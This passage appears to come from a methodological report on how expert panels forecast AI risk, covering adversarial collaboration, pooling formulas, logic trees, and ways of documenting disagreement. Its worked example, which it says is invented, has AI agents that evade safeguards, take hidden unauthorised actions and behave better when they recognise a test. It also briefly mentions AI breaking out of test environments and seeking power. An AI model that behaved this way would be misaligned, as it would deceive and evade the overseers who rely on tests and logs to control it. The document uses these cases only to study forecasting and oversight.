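Both groups seem to have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert predicted 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

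These errors are a reason to distrust slow timelines from the same forecasters. They are weaker evidence about whether fast progress leads to catastrophe, which was a large part of the dispute. The sceptics in the collaboration already expected powerful AI this century, but doubted that it would have both a reason and the means to kill everyone.

As of October 2026, Rosenberg and colleagues do not appear to have declared any of the questions due by 2030 resolved. Some could resolve early, but their conditions are strict. The METR question requires credible evidence that an evaluator has established all three abilities, in the real world or in a close simulation. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment would not settle the question, since it might still be unable to copy itself or pay for the computers it needs. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the website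 LessWrong noted that one version of the shutdown condition would be much harder to meet than the others. The largest AI models run on specialised hardware, and human engineers would need a team to do the same job.

Other questions leave room for dispute. One is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. Pausing and retraining the system might or might not count as disabling it, so a panel writing its own cruxes should decide such cases in advance. Some events would also matter less than their publicity suggests. A confirmed AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics would settle another question on the list, but that question was worth nothing to the median sceptic and only 0.3% as much as an oracle to the median concerned participant.

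Participants may also not react to the answers as they predicted. Concerned participants mostly did not expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, but three lowered theirs during the project because of political attention to AI. More thought can also change the predictions. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median chance of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. In forecasts that took about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters. A panel should spend about an hour on any crux it plans to publish.

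The Forecasting Research Institute's public repository of the project's code and data, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's predictions about how the cruxes would change their mind. The Institute could learn a good deal before 2030 by asking the same 22 people for new forecasts and comparing those with their earlier predictions.

### Scholars who finished a joint study

Adversarial collaboration is more common in the social sciences, where opponents can often run an experiment together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 such projects, and 29 scholars from 13 projects replied. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, and 24% said nobody had. The other 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each theory held in different circumstances.

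Nobody said the results favoured the other side more than their own. Five thought their opponents should have changed their minds more. Yet 27 of the 29 would take part in another adversarial collaboration, nine of them only under the right conditions. Most rated the resulting research above their other work, and they reported little personal conflict.

This is probably too optimistic, because the respondents all came from projects that were complete or nearly so. People who quit in anger would have described different experiences. The survey also relied on scholars' memories of their earlier beliefs, while Rosenberg and colleagues recorded forecasts at the start and the end. Even in this favourable sample, scholars rarely gave up a theory, so the small shift in views on AI risk looks fairly normal.

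The AI forecasters also had a harder task, because they could not run an experiment on a catastrophe in 2100. When Mellers and colleagues brought together two camps of researchers who disagreed about how people perceive minorities, the camps' confidence moved closer after they saw new data. The AI forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk wait a long time to learn whether they were right and have few good near-term signs to go by.

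### Should they have agreed?

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree if they have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. The participants in the collaboration still disagreed at the end, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because they started with different beliefs. It also can't determine whose starting beliefs were better.

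A more practical complaint is that some participants gave their opponents almost no credit. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% allows a 5% chance that the concerned group's forecast of 25% is the right one to use. His forecast should then be 95% of 0.1% plus 5% of 25%, or about 1.3%. To stay near 0.1%, he must be almost certain that the concerned group's forecast is the wrong one to use. A concerned participant at 25% who gave the sceptics the same 5% chance would fall only to about 24%. Giving opponents equal credit therefore requires a much larger proportional change from people with very low forecasts. The sceptics could reply that this rule would let anyone raise everyone else's forecast by giving a high enough number, however weak their argument.

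One commenter on the summary drew the opposite lesson, that when a complicated argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, the argument is probably not good enough. He also suspected the concerned group of bias, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right. His argument has some force, but the superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on political questions that resolved within about two years, and the tournament suggests that they were poor at predicting AI progress. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade most of the concerned group.

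Agreement is a poor measure of a panel's success, because members can agree when they are tired or when they defer to a senior colleague. A better measure is whether the panel can now explain its disagreement. The collaboration did moderately well by that measure. It made simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation and showed that timing accounts for much of the dispute. But its best shared crux would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement, so most of the gap would remain after 2030. Several surprises at once might move participants further, but they did not say how they would react to that.

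### Arguing the other side

Participants in the collaboration summarised the opposing case, which is easier than building it, as none of them had to do. The sceptics' summary left out the argument that survival needs many things to go right. A sceptic assigned to defend a forecast of 20% would have had to find steps and probabilities that produce it, and would probably have noticed the omission.

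Assigned advocacy might also produce better cruxes. People looking for evidence that would change their own minds tend to focus on considerations they already find important, which may be why the two groups' lists had so little in common. Someone assigned to argue for the other side has a reason to ask what would persuade people who don't share that side's assumptions.

The convener could test whether the advocates have understood the case they argued. After defending the concerned view, a sceptic would predict the concerned group's median answer to each crux question. For example, she might predict what their median forecast would be if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle. The correct answer in 2023 was 2%, while the median sceptic's forecast would not have changed. The convener already has the answers, so scoring takes minutes. As with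 reciprocal scoring, people earn points for predicting others' forecasts, but here no one has a reason to misreport their own belief. Nobody appears to have tried this on an AI risk panel.

Assigned roles could distort the forecasts the search depends on. In the debating tournaments, 15 minutes of preparation produced a gap of about seven points between the two sides' factual beliefs. The best shared crux is expected to narrow a gap by about one point. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and persuades herself to go up by one percentage point will report 1.1%, which is 11 times her original forecast. If she and her opponent swapped sides and their forecasts then converged, the convener could not tell whether they had learned something or had each come to believe the position they were assigned.

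A cautious design would use assigned roles to find the cruxes but not to measure them. Advocates would propose events as cruxes during the exchange, and the evaluators would then estimate how likely each event is and how it would change their forecasts. Members who sincerely hold opposing views should do at least part of the search without an assigned role, because only they can say what would change their minds.

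## Combining the forecasts into one judgement

After the search for cruxes, the integrator still has to turn several numbers into one result. In the invented example, the three briefs put the chance of an AI agent causing $1 billion of damage by the end of 2030 at 1%, 10% and 40%, and each of the three evaluators has also made a private forecast. Averaging all six numbers would be a mistake, because the briefs and the forecasts answer different questions.

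The 40% in the evasion brief is the chance of the harm if agents do evade safeguards. An advocate who drew that model by lot would write 40% however likely she thought the model was to be right, so the figure is not her own estimate of the risk. An evaluator's forecast estimates the actual risk, which depends on how likely each model is to be right.

The panel needs two calculations. Each evaluator weights the models to produce a forecast, and the integrator then pools the forecasts. Evaluators can use the evidence and probabilities in the briefs when weighting the models, but the integrator should not include the briefs in the pool. The integrator can include an advocate's private forecast if the convener decided beforehand to count it, despite the risk that the role has shifted it.

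### Weighting the models

One evaluator has read the briefs and questioned the advocates. She gives a 50% probability to the model in which safeguards keep pace, 30% to the one in which they lag and 20% to evasion. Her forecast is the weighted average:

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.5%

This is the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of the models is right. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that all look the same to her today, her weights put 500 in the group where safeguards keep pace, and the harm happens in 5 of those, or 1%. Safeguards lag in another 300, and the harm happens in 30 of those. Agents evade the safeguards in the remaining 200, and the harm happens in 80 of those. The total is 115 in 1,000, and any other answer would contradict her figures.

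Forecasters often combine probabilities with the geometric mean of odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 10% becomes 1/9. With the same weights, the calculation is:

(1/99)^0.5 × (1/9)^0.3 × (2/3)^0.2 ≈ 0.048

Odds of 0.048 correspond to a probability of about 4.6%, which would leave out 69 of the 115 worlds in which the harm happens. If the forecast in the brief on safeguards that keep pace had been 0% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would have been zero regardless of the other forecasts. The weighted average would have fallen only to 11%.

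Evasion accounts for 8 of the 11.5 points with only a fifth of the weight, so the evaluators should think hardest about how likely that model is. The weights are probabilities, and new evidence should change them. Suppose auditors check a year of agents' logs for actions that nobody noticed at the time. The evaluator thinks they have a 5% chance of finding several if safeguards keep pace, 20% if safeguards lag and 70% if agents evade them. If the auditors do find several, Bayes' rule raises the weight on evasion from 20% to 62% and her forecast to 27.7%. If they don't, the weight falls to 8% and the forecast to 6.8%. (This assumes that the finding doesn't change the chance of harm within each model.)

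### Adding up separate pathways

Additive models don't need weights. If three pathways have an 8%, 5% and 2% chance of causing the harm and are independent, the chance that at least one does is 14.3%. A panel that doesn't know how the pathways are related can still say that the total lies between 8%, if the smaller risks materialise only when the largest does, and 15%, the sum of the three, if no two ever happen together. This range widens as the panel adds pathways.

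Many panels will have rival models that each apply to several pathways. Suppose the 1%, 10% and 40% cover only damage to payment systems, and the same models give a 0.4%, 4% and 18% chance of a separate $1 billion loss of cloud data. The evaluator's weighted averages are 11.5% for payments and 5% for data. Treating these as independent gives a 15.9% chance of at least one loss. But the losses aren't independent, since evasion would make both more likely. She should combine the pathways within each model before applying the weights, which gives 14.9%.

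That correction is small, but it raises the chance of both losses happening from 0.6% to 1.6%, which would matter to anyone planning for several failures at once.

### The center, body and range

SSHAC, the committee that wrote the procedure for earthquake studies, also developed a way to represent many models in one result. Under the NRC's current guidelines, the aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the upper and lower limits.

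Earthquake scientists usually combine forecasts with a logic tree. Each uncertain part of the calculation is a node, and each possible model or value at that node is a branch. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at a node add up to 1. Multiplying the weights along a path through the tree gives the weight of that combination of models and values. Analysts calculate the hazard for every path, then report the mean, the median and other percentiles.

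The evaluator can expand her forecast into a small probability tree if she is also unsure how often an unstopped action would cost $1 billion. For example, she might give equal weight to half the figure in each brief and to one and a half times that figure.

| Model | Damage step | Weight of the path | Chance of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards keep pace | Low | 25% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards keep pace | High | 25% | 1.5% |
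| Safeguards lag | Low | 15% | 5% |
| Safeguards lag | High | 15% | 15% |
| Agents evade safeguards | Low | 10% | 20% |
| Agents evade safeguards | High | 10% | 60% |

The mean is still 11.5%, but half the weight is on paths that give 1.5% or less, and a fifth is on paths that give 20% or more. In an earthquake study, the paths give rates, such as how often the ground will shake beyond a certain strength, and the spread shows how uncertain the true rate is. By contrast, the $1 billion loss is a single event that will either happen by 2030 or not, so only the mean matters to someone betting on it. The spread still shows readers how far the forecast could move once the panel learns which model is right.

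Under the guidelines, evaluators should not give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to seem inclusive. When a harm is rare, even a small weight can greatly change the combined estimate. A 2% weight on a model that makes the harm 90% likely adds 1.8 percentage points to the combined estimate, which is more than the entire risk if safeguards keep pace.

The NRC also thinks these distributions tend to be too narrow, partly because experts stick to published models. Adding branches to the tree doesn't necessarily help. The tree in the Swiss power station study had about 10^26 combinations, but even a tree that large can miss much of the range if its models are similar. Some earthquake projects therefore take one "backbone" model and scale its results up and down. An AI panel whose briefs all rely on the same benchmark could likewise scale the probabilities drawn from it.

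Combining the forecasts does not require the evaluators to agree. Hanks and colleagues write that consensus is "not required nor even sought". They expect evaluators to widen their distributions as they learn what the others think, whereas a group trying to agree might narrow them. The evaluators are not a random sample of experts, so two out of three favouring a model does not justify giving it a weight of two-thirds. Voting on which model is most likely would be worse, because if the panel chose the one in which safeguards keep pace, it would publish a forecast of 1% and discard the model that accounts for most of the risk.

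### Pooling the people

The other two evaluators read the same briefs and chose different weights.

| Evaluator | Safeguards keep pace | Safeguards lag | Agents evade safeguards | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 20% | 11.5% |
| Second | 70% | 25% | 5% | 5.2% |
| Third | 30% | 35% | 35% | 17.8% |

Their average forecast is 11.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 10.4%. The choice of formula matters little here, but far more when forecasts are orders of magnitude apart. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The average of those medians is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

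The case for the geometric mean is that extreme forecasts may contain information. Suppose a member of the public puts the chance of a power failure at 10%, and an engineer who knows the grid puts it at 0.1%. If the engineer finds another safety system and lowers her figure to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

The geometric mean of odds has a property called external Bayesianity. If everyone learns the same fact and agrees on how strongly it supports each outcome, the panel gets the same answer whether it pools before or after updating. For example, suppose two people put a risk at 10% and 50%, then learn something that multiplies the odds by four. The geometric mean gives 57% in either order. A simple average of the probabilities gives 63% if they pool first and 55% if they update first.

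This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the simple average also gives 63% in either order if the panel uses Bayes' rule to increase the weight of someone who expected the new evidence. That person has earned more trust than someone the evidence surprised, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same however well each person predicted the evidence.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, with no idea which to trust. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, the experts are like rival models and the average is correct. If each knows something the other doesn't, the geometric mean may do better. Members of a real panel usually share some evidence and hold some alone, so theory doesn't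 determine which method to use.

The available data favour the geometric mean of odds, at least for ordinary questions. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared formulas on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean beat both the average and the median. On nearly 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the average. These questions resolved within a few years at most, and few were about anything like a catastrophe.

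Satopää and colleagues did better still by extremising, which means pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%. This can help when each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. It gave no clear benefit on the Metaculus questions, and it is risky for rare harms because it lowers forecasts that are already low. One version, which raises the odds to the power of 2.5, would cut the evaluators' 10.4% to 0.5%.

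The geometric mean of the odds can also give a careless answer too much influence. If five people say 10% and a sixth says 0.0001%, the geometric mean is equivalent to a probability of 1.6%, while the average is 8.3% and the median is 10%. A convener could reasonably use the geometric mean for forecasts that take everything into account, but should first ask anyone with an extreme number to explain it. The convener should also calculate the average and the median to see whether the choice matters.

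### Whose forecast should count for more

Giving every forecaster the same weight is simple and prevents accusations of favouritism. It is also hard to improve on, because it takes many questions to measure skill. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.15 and another's is 0.18, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The convener would need about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting which forecaster is better. With 20 questions, luck could easily put the worse forecaster ahead.

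On the Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the geometric mean's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.116, a larger gain than any from changing the formula. This supports using the panel's second forecasts instead of mixing them with the first.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way to weight experts by accuracy. Experts first answer questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, they usually give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Experts gain weight if the true values fall within their ranges about 90% of the time and above their middle estimates about half the time, and if their ranges are narrow. Those who perform too badly get no weight.

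Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the questions in each to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined statistical accuracy with narrowness. But equal weights did better on accuracy alone, so the advantage came from narrower ranges. The result is mixed for a panel on AI risk, where false precision may do more damage than a wide range.

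A panel could also agree on weights through discussion, as the evaluating team does in a level 3 earthquake study. The National Academies reviewers suggested that weights chosen by judgement may be at least as valid as those from a formula, but they did not test this. In an experiment by David Seaver (1978), discussion did not make small groups more accurate than a mathematical combination of their members' answers, although the members liked it more. Consensus also barely improved on the average when Sniezek's students forecast a shop's sales. Discussion is better used for weighting models, where people can exchange evidence, than for deciding whose opinion deserves more respect. Similarly, in level 4 earthquake studies, each expert argues for a tree in front of the others, and the facilitator then generally gives all the trees equal weight.

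Past accuracy is an even weaker guide when the harm is rare. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to every event on a list of independent disasters and another gives 10%. If none of the disasters happens, the list needs at least 25 events for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by ten to one. Distinguishing 0.1% from 1% equally well takes 255 events, and the question of whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 supplies only one.

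A forecaster's accuracy on other questions is useful evidence only if those questions require the same skill. A panel could therefore apply track records to individual steps of a risk model. Someone who has predicted safety test results well for several years deserves extra weight when forecasting how many unauthorised actions safeguards will stop in next year's tests. That record is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether an unstopped action in 2030 would cost $1 billion.

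### Belief, plausibility and the single number

All of these methods end in a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a probability alone hides how little experts know. It proposes adding two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

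He illustrates them with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one marked with a star and two blank. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. A reasonable probability is 1/3, based on the one star among the three sides seen.

For AI risk, Lohn would have experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 25% certain it will happen, 75% certain it won't and no ignorance. She might also mean 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, which would mean she has almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 25% could hold the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against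 it. It would therefore be useful for a panel to ask its members which of these they mean.

Calculating with these numbers is a problem because the result depends on how the ignorance is treated. Lohn gets 25% from the expert with 99.6% ignorance by leaving the ignorance out and dividing 0.1 by 0.4. If he had split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, he would have got 49.9%.

Combining experts' judgements is even harder. In one of his examples, one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. Dempster's rule, a standard method, treats each judgement as independent evidence that catastrophe is unlikely and combines them into a figure of 4.2%, lower than either expert's. Yager's rule counts the conflict between them as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the 85% and 80% instead represent the experts'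 ignorance about whether catastrophe will happen, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%.

Members of an AI panel mostly read the same evidence, so both rules would count much of it twice. Lohn recommends a version of the geometric mean for shared evidence. He acknowledges that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He defends the approach mainly as a way to understand and communicate risk, and treats accuracy as a secondary aim.

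A single probability is easier to act on than a range. Suppose a regulator could require a $100 million safeguard that would prevent the $1 billion loss. At 11.5%, the safeguard saves at least $115 million on average, so it is worth requiring. With a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, the average saving is between $30 million and $320 million, and the regulator still needs a rule for choosing within that range. A single probability also lets the panel measure its accuracy with the Brier score. A range of 3% to 32% is harder to check, because the panel could claim to have been right almost whatever happened.

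The panel can get much of the benefit of bounds with ordinary arithmetic. Before the roles were assigned, each member privately stated the probability that none of the models is right. If an evaluator puts this at 10%, her three models together contribute 90% of 11.5%, or about 10.4%. The remaining 10% could add anything from 0 to 10 percentage points, so the total lies between 10.4% and 20.4%. She can publish those limits with her best guess and explain that the gap between them comes from routes to harm that nobody has described. She should also answer Lohn's two questions, which are how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong it is that the harm won't.

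### When to publish more than one estimate

A panel should always publish the estimate for each model and the range of weights, since this takes almost no effort. Deciding whether to publish separate overall forecasts for different groups of members is harder. The convener should set the rules before seeing any numbers, or members may choose whichever presentation suits their side. Nobody appears to have tested such rules on an AI risk panel, so the rules below rest on judgement.

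| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| All the forecasts lead to the same decision | One pooled estimate and the range |
| The forecasts fall on both sides of a limit that matters to readers | Separate estimates |
| Reasonable pooling formulas lead to different decisions | Separate estimates, with the result of each formula |
| The forecasts form two clusters with almost nobody between them | Separate estimates and the number of people in each cluster |
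| Members have different harms or dates in mind | No pooled estimate until everyone has answered the same question |
| Only the former advocates disagree, each leaning towards the assigned model | The evaluators' estimate, with the advocates' forecasts shown separately |

If a regulator will refuse any AI agent with more than a 2% chance of causing the loss, the three evaluators can publish a single estimate, because even their lowest forecast is 5.2%. If their forecasts were 0.12% and 20%, like the medians in the adversarial collaboration, the regulator would refuse the agent based on the average of 10.1% but approve it based on the geometric mean of 1.7%. The decision would then depend on the formula, so readers need to see that the experts disagree. The panel should still calculate a pooled figure and name the formula, because many readers who get two numbers will average them anyway.

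## Recording the reasons behind each estimate

Even if a panel publishes every forecast and its pooling formula, readers may not know why one evaluator gave the evasion model a weight of 20% and another gave it 5%. Those weights largely determine the result. If an evaluator moves one percentage point of weight from the model in which safeguards keep pace to the evasion model, her forecast rises by 0.39 points.

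The convener can test whether the record explains such choices by giving it to an outsider, with no other material, and asking which evidence supports a given number, whose judgement produced it and what would change it.

The convener can make it harder for the outsider to fake an answer to the last question. One evaluator said her forecast would rise from 11.5% to 27.7% if auditors found several hidden actions in a year of agents' logs. The convener removes that answer from the outsider's copy and asks the outsider to predict how the finding would change her forecast. If the outsider expects it to stay near 11.5%, the record has not conveyed her reasoning, even if it cites many sources.

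### What climate scientists write down

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors for a traceable account of each main finding. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines this as a description of the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and of the degree of agreement within the evidence and among experts. The account belongs in the text of the chapter.

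Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Where possible, they combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. This level is not a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings.

Probabilities have their own vocabulary, in which "unlikely" means 0% to 33% and "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. The evaluators' forecasts of 11.5% and 17.8% would both be "unlikely", which hides a difference that a regulator might care about. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range when authors know enough to give one. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside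 the words helped.

Under the guidance, authors should also rate a conditional finding separately from the event it depends on. This suits risk models well. For example, records of past computer outages might be robust evidence about how much damage an action would do if it weren't stopped, even if the evidence on whether agents can get past safeguards is limited.

Before they start writing, authors should decide where they will describe a range of views and where they need a collective one, and agree on a fair way to reach it. They might also write down their individual assessments before discussing them, much as an AI panel collects private forecasts. The panel could ask for two sentences of explanation with each forecast, which would show later whether an evaluator's published reasons were the ones she started with.

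An outsider who reads an account that follows this guidance should learn a good deal about the evidence. They may learn less about whose judgement produced a finding, because the guidance doesn't call for individual authors to identify their contributions. A rating of low agreement also doesn't show whether experts dispute the data or only what the data mean.

### What reviewers of earthquake studies see

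Earthquake studies that follow the SSHAC process must document every model the evaluators considered, including those they gave zero weight, and the NRC wants the project report to explain each exclusion. For data, the NRC recommends following the example of a large study of the central and eastern United States, which used tables to list everything the evaluators had looked at, what they relied on and how heavily. The report is meant to show someone reading it years later what the team knew at the time.

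Peer reviewers follow the work from the beginning.

| Stage | What the reviewers see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The project plan and the choice of evaluators | Comment on both |
| First two workshops | The data, and the debate between proponents | Observe, raise concerns at the end of the day, and send written comments |
| Working meetings | The evaluators building their model, with at least one reviewer present | Report back to the other reviewers |
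| Third workshop | The preliminary model | Question the evaluators directly |
| Before the report is written | The final model, at a briefing | Ask for the reasons behind each branch and weight |
| Draft report | The full text | Send comments, each of which gets a written answer |
| End | The final report | Write a closure letter |

The briefing keeps the reviewers informed after the third workshop, when they see little of the evaluators' work and might otherwise first learn of a changed weight from the draft. An AI panel with two outside reviewers could copy most of this with little extra work by letting the reviewers read the briefs, attend the exchange and see the evaluators' weights before anyone writes the assessment. Reviewers who receive only a finished document can't easily tell whether the reasons came before the numbers.

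The closure letter covers whether the team followed the process, represented the range of defensible views and documented its work. The reviewers judge whether the evaluators have justified their weights, not whether the reviewers would have chosen the same ones, so the letter is not a second opinion on the risk. The reviewers must also reach a consensus, so one reviewer's doubts may not appear in the letter. An AI panel with only two reviewers could publish a letter from each.

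Good records also help a later panel decide whether an estimate is out of date. The NRC advises checking whether the reasons for a result have changed even if the result has not. Suppose the first evaluator returns a year later and changes her weight for safeguards that keep pace from 50% to 17%, for safeguards that lag from 30% to 73%, and for evasion from 20% to 10%. Her forecast is still 11.5%, but she now thinks the main problem is slow progress on safeguards. A regulator who looked only at the forecast would miss a good reason to change policy.

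The US Department of Energy requires a review of the hazard assessments for its nuclear sites at least every ten years. That would be far too slow for AI, where evidence can become obsolete within a year. A panel assessing AI risk could review its estimates annually, or sooner if an event it listed as a crux occurs.

### How international AI assessments report disagreement

Forty experts wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in the three months after their first meeting in March 2026. Their mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The report covers both opportunities and risks. It cites nearly 400 numbered sources, so a reader can usually find the study behind a figure, but disputes are easier to trace in some passages than in others.

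The treatment of economic growth is the most helpful because it shows readers what the experts disagree about. The panel gives several forecasts of AI's effect and cites an exercise in which economists and other experts made predictions under different assumptions about AI progress. A footnote explains that most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb AI. The figures are harder to follow. The main text presents 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity, while the footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would normally include improvements unrelated to AI. A reader has to check the original study to find out which is right.

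The panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs. It treats the difference as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects work. Readers can trace the data through the references, but the panel does not say in this passage why institutions would account for the difference better than, for instance, the age of the workers in the American figure.

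A passage on elections is even weaker. The panel writes that some experts link recent cases to interference using AI and others dispute this, then suggests that the cases may point to a recurring pattern. The panel does not identify the experts on either side or give their reasons in this passage.

Tracing also catches mistakes. According to the executive summary, AI-run laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. The passage in the body, which has a reference, describes a tenfold increase in the amount of data they process. A laboratory could process ten times as much data without discovering materials ten times as fast. Many ministers will read only the summary, which gives no reference for the claim.

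Readers know even less about disagreement within the panel. A disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by an earlier advisory body, has a similar disclaimer but calls its text a "majority consensus". Neither disclaimer shows how many members objected to a given sentence. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the newer report for smoothing over disagreement that the panel was mandated to document. The criticism is fair about the members' own views, but the passage on growth does explain a dispute among other researchers. The panel could do better in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

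The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in 2026, grew out of an AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, its principles require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Having to explain why rules out the kind of sentence that the UN panel wrote about elections. But the principle concerns disagreement in the wider expert community, so the writers could follow it without revealing how they themselves were divided over a finding.

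### A record for each disputed claim

A report on one risk can be more precise than a report on the whole of AI. The panel writing it can keep a short entry for every claim that affects a forecast. The entry below uses the example of the AI agents, and all its evidence is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Tests make agents look safer than they are, because agents behave better when they recognise a test |
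| Risk model | Agents evade safeguards (the claim affects the model's weight) |
| Who argued it | The evasion advocate, who drew the model by lot |
| Evidence | In 30 of 200 test runs, agents noted that they might be in a test. They tried an unauthorised action in 1 of those 30 runs and in 34 of the other 170 |
| Strongest objection | The 30 runs may simply have offered less temptation |
| Reply | Testers repeated 20 of the 30 without the details that gave the test away, and agents tried an unauthorised action in 4 |
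| Evaluators' finding | Accepted in part. Agents probably behave better when they recognise a test, but 20 repeats are few, and nothing here shows that agents hide their actions at work |
| Effect on the forecasts | First evaluator: 11.5%, or 7.6% without the claim. Second: 5.2% either way. Third: 17.8%, or 15.9% without it |
| What would change the finding | An audit of a year of agents' logs. The first evaluator would move to 27.7% if it found several hidden actions and to 6.8% if it did not |

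To record the claim's effect on the forecasts, the convener asks each evaluator what weights they would give the models if the claim had to be withdrawn. The first evaluator would cut the weight on evasion from 20% to 10% and move the difference to safeguards that keep pace. The third would do the same, cutting evasion from 35% to 30%. The average forecast would fall from 11.5% to about 9.6%, so the claim adds roughly two percentage points.

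The effects of withdrawing individual claims cannot simply be added together. If either of two claims would have persuaded an evaluator by itself, withdrawing one would change nothing, but withdrawing both might halve the forecast. The convener should therefore also ask how the forecast would change without whole groups of claims that depend on the same evidence, such as all those based on one company's tests.

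The second evaluator's answer needs an explanation too. He agrees that agents recognise some tests but leaves his forecast at 5.2%. He may have already assumed this when he made the forecast, or he may think that behaving well in a test is very different from deceiving a bank's security staff. If he added a sentence saying which, readers would know his reason and a future advocate would have something specific to answer.

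A reasonable rule is to write an entry only for claims that would move at least one evaluator's forecast by a percentage point or that a member disputes. If that produces 15 entries and each takes 40 minutes, they will take ten hours in total. Whoever drafts the assessment can write them.

### Briefs that outlive the argument

Assigned advocacy makes such entries easier to complete. If nobody in an ordinary discussion believed in evasion, the minutes might contain one line dismissing it. After an exchange, the panel has a four-page case, a list of objections and the advocate's replies, even if the evaluators give the model no weight. If auditors find hidden actions in 2028, the next panel can reopen the case and see which objection has failed.

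Readers may mistake a brief for its author's opinion. Suppose a well-known engineer thinks agents have a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, but she is assigned to argue for the evasion model and writes that the chance is 40%. A journalist could quote her accurately and still mislead readers. Team B's conclusions leaked, so a panel should expect a striking brief to circulate without its context.

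Every page of a brief should state that the panel assigned the position, because people share single pages and screenshots without the cover note. The panel can also put the engineer's own statement about which parts she believes at the top of the brief instead of in an appendix. Stating the condition alongside each probability can help too, since "If agents evade safeguards, the chance of the loss is 40%" is harder to misquote than "the chance of the loss is 40%".

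Evaluators can also choose their weights by instinct and then search the briefs for reasons, which would produce entries that look much like honest ones. Reviewers can partly check for this by comparing the published reasons with the two sentences each evaluator wrote with a private forecast. If an evaluator first cited the log data and her published entry cites the test results, the reviewers should ask her why her reason changed. She may have a good answer, since the exchange is supposed to change people's minds.

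### Names, codes and minority statements

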